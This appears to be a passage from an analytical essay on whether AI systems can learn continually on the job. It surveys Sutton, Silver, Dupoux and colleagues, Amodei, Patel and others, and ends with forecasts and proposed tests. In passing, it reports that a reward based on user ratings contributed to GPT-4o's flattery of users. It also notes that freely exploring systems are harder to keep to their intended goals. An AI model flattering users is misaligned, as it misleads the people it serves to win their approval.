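Richard Sutton thinks the problem is more fundamental than AI's limits in office work. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, he and Khurram Javed described the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. Sutton estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also objects to the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual.

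The hypothesis is surely right that no training set can be complete. Data collected in January cannot contain a convention that tablib's maintainers adopt in March, but an agent with fixed weights can read about the convention in April. The size of the world therefore means that agents need new information, but it doesn't follow that the information has to go into the weights. Silver and Sutton (2025) allow for this in a footnote to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, where they count adaptation in context as a form of learning by trial and error.

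Their essay is mainly about where improvement comes from. They argue that a system that only imitates people cannot go far beyond what people know, and that future agents should learn from long streams of their own experience. Rewards should be *grounded*, meaning they measure the consequences of an action. Someone who eats a cake and says how it tastes gives a grounded reward, while an expert who judges the recipe in advance does not.

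Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more with a proof checker. It then reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is impressive evidence for learning from experience, but a proof checker gives perfect feedback on whether a proof is correct, and most jobs have nothing like it. For those jobs, Silver and Sutton suggest combining several signals into a reward and adjusting the combination based on the user's satisfaction. For a user who wants to get fitter, the signals might include heart rate and sleep. Relying on user satisfaction is risky, since a reward based on users' ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

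Sutton's most sceptical claim is that generative AI is incapable of real discovery because it imitates well but cannot evaluate its own output. He made this argument in June, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is strong evidence against it, and Claude did not need continual learning to help produce the proof. Sutton could reply that Lean did the evaluating, but that would support only the more modest claim that models need an outside check to make discoveries, which scientists also need and get from experiments and colleagues.

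Patel interviewed Sutton in 2025 and was only partly persuaded. In a follow-up essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argues that imitating people gives a model a head start on learning from experience, so the two approaches are complementary. He also thinks a future method of fine-tuning models during use might reproduce continual learning. Sutton wants a new design in which every component keeps learning.

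### Choosing what to learn

In current AI, engineers decide what a model learns, when and from which data. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, say that developers have "outsourced" learning to human experts, and propose a design that would take over this work. It has three parts:

- **System A** learns by observation, building a model that predicts what it will see.
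- **System B** learns by acting and finding out what happens.
- **System M** watches signals such as surprise and uncertainty, and decides which kind of learning to use and on what data.

A toddler with a new toy does something similar, sometimes poking at it and sometimes watching another child. For an agent working in a codebase, System A would learn what the code usually does and System B would try out fixes. If one module kept behaving in ways the agent didn't predict, System M might switch the agent from editing to studying that module's tests.

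The rules in System M would stay fixed during an agent's life. To find good rules, developers would simulate whole lives and keep the rules that worked best, much as evolution does. Each life would supply only one data point, so Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to take millions of simulated lives. They offer the design as a roadmap and acknowledge that it would require realistic, very fast simulators. They also warn that the more freely a system explores, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to its intended goals.

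Dupoux and colleagues are right that people still do much of the work. In the experiments on self-distillation and sparse memory fine-tuning, for example, the researchers chose everything the models were taught. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, similarly told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was solving. However, Dupoux and colleagues' claim that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" is true only of the models' weights. An agent that reads a module's tests after a failed fix has chosen what to learn next, though what it learns goes into its context, not its weights.

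Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that the missing ability is a major obstacle. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, updating a model's weights during use would not be enough by itself. A programmer told that her patch needs a changelog entry may realise that the maintainers want users kept informed, and update the documentation too. A model that learned only to add changelog entries would need a separate correction for the documentation, even if it remembered every correction permanently.

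### Anthropic's optimism

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Amodei gave his reasons in February 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that training already gives models much broader knowledge than any person has, and that in-context learning works like a weaker, shorter version of learning on the job, with a million tokens equal to what a person could read in days or weeks. Amodei thinks these two abilities may be enough to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", and are certainly enough for trillions of dollars in revenue. He also saw a good chance that a single model could learn on the job within a year or two.

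Amodei's best example is programming. He said that users of Claude Code have many complaints, but that the model's lack of a year's experience at their company is not one of the main ones. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase is itself a written memory. Amodei took this as support for his own view, since it means a model can read in minutes what takes a new employee six months to learn.

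Both points are fair, and which matters more depends on how much of what a job requires is written down. Even in programming, much of it isn't. For example, maintainers reject some patches that pass the tests because of unwritten preferences. A video editor's sense of what an audience enjoys is even harder to find in written records, although Amodei expects a model to learn it from past edits, viewers' comments and asking the staff questions.

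Patel also argues in his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if developers have to build practice environments for one skill after another, their models must lack the core of human learning. Amodei answers in the interview that the environments are not meant to cover every skill. Early language models generalized poorly until developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet, and he expects practice on a broad range of tasks to have the same effect. The experiments on reinforcement learning give his view some support, since practice on mathematics partly carried over to conversation.

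### The forecasts so far

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds that AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032 | Open |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Douglas | 2025 | A satisfying solution in 2026 | Not met so far |
| Amodei | February 2026 | A good chance of a solution within one or two years | Open until early 2028 |
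| Amodei | February 2026 | Roughly even odds that an AI video editor matches a person with six months' experience within one to three years | Open until early 2029 |

In a reply to Patel, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said he expects AI to speed up AI research so much that advances that seem likely in 2032 will come years earlier. In the scenario, developers fine-tune models every week and then every day, partly on data from real work, with a clumsy form of continual learning in early 2027. Part of this came early with Cursor's live training of Composer, although Composer does not learn any particular customer's job.

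Douglas's forecast has less than a month left, and no company has publicly shown a model that keeps learning from its work as an employee does. Anthropic's own products still have fixed weights and rely on notes. Notes could count as a satisfying solution if they worked well enough, but the gains measured so far are too small. In Continual Learning Bench, for example, the gain was a quarter of the possible improvement. Newer models may do better, because they seem to use notes more effectively.

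Several prominent researchers are betting that the large laboratories' current methods will not be enough. Fortune (2026) reports that Jerry Tworek left OpenAI to start Core Automation, which aims to build systems that learn continuously, and that Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs is pursuing the same goal. David Silver has also left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. These moves show that well-informed people think the problem is important and unsolved, but not that any of them has a solution.

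### Long contexts and notes

Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, and estimates of the memory required support this view. If a job produces a million tokens worth keeping each week, six months of work would take 26 million tokens. In a model shaped like Llama 3 70B, the key-value cache would occupy about 8.5 terabytes, but savings like those in DeepSeek-V4 would reduce it to about 170 gigabytes.

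Using all that text well is harder. Patel notes that people report models getting worse as their contexts grow. Amodei replies that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than it later has to handle, and that they could fix this. But training on longer contexts might not be enough, because the best system in Continual Learning Bench hardly improved at poker even with its whole history in its context.

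Harrington and colleagues conclude that methods that change only the prompt are insufficient in most of the situations they tested. But they mostly used a model with 8 billion weights, and a small model is likely to write poor notes and use them badly. So their result is weak evidence about how much notes can help the strongest models.

A better test would give two copies of a strong model the same six months of work. One would only keep notes, while the other would also update its weights, and experienced employees would do the same tasks for comparison. If the copy with only notes improved until it matched the employees, weight updates would be unnecessary for that job. If it levelled off while the other copy kept improving, notes would not be enough.

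### Frequent retraining

Developers could also let each new model learn from the work of earlier ones. Last Week in AI (2026) lists several releases from Anthropic and OpenAI in September alone, with GPT-6.1 Sol coming a week after GPT-6 Sol, but many of these releases were mainly cheaper versions of existing models. Their number is therefore weak evidence of how much the companies learned from deployment.

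Central retraining works well for lessons that many customers share, such as how to recover from a common software error, but poorly for private lessons, because a company may not want its records in a model that its competitors use. It also makes an agent's learning depend on the developer's schedule, so agents that relied on new releases to learn their jobs would have to wait when the developer delayed training or release. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

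A developer could test whether retraining passes on experience by training on the records of a random half of the companies that volunteer, then testing the old and new models at all of them without notes. Suppose the success rate rises from 50% to 60% at the companies whose records the developer left out, and from 50% to 68% at the others. Of the 18-point gain at the second group, ten points would be general progress and eight would come from experience of the particular workplace. If both groups improved equally, the new model would be better in general, but each company would still have to teach it the job.

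### A continual learning overhang?

An *overhang* is progress that existing methods already make possible but nobody has yet achieved. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, argues that continual learning may be an example. Models have an enormous amount of knowledge in their weights and an excellent short-term memory in their context, but nothing moves information from one to the other. If a method for doing this works at full scale, AI could advance very suddenly.

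The essay's main candidates are two Google designs, Titans and Hope. Titans adds a small memory network that changes its weights while the model is in use, storing more when the input is surprising. Hope, the model from *Nested Learning*, has several blocks that update at different speeds. In one experiment, models learned Manchu and then Kalamang from text in their context. With standard in-context learning, the model lost much of its Manchu after learning Kalamang, while a version with three levels of memory kept nearly all of it.

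These tests used small models. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model 1.3 billion, though the researchers also added Hope's memory blocks to a Llama model with 8 billion. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author of *Nested Learning*, how close the work had come to continual learning, he said it might be enough but he doubted it. Liu told Transformer that such methods probably just make a model forget a little less.

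Sutton and Javed disagree with the overhang argument because they think deep learning needs fundamentally new ideas. A reader commenting on the essay objects more specifically that the right training data is missing. Books and web pages rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and gradually improving, so a model trained on them may never learn how to learn from a job. If the commenter is right, making Titans larger would not be enough, but training it on long records of real work might be.

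Some evidence suggests that scale helps, since self-distillation performed better relative to ordinary fine-tuning in larger models. The essay also suggests that continual learning could speed up the growth of METR's time horizons, as reasoning models did. Horizons have since begun to double faster anyway, so a future acceleration would not show that continual learning had been achieved.

A more direct test would use the same method to teach models of increasing size a hundred skills each, one after another. If the larger models learned the later skills just as well and forgot less of the earlier ones, the overhang argument would look much stronger. If forgetting kept accumulating at every size, better algorithms or different training data would be necessary.
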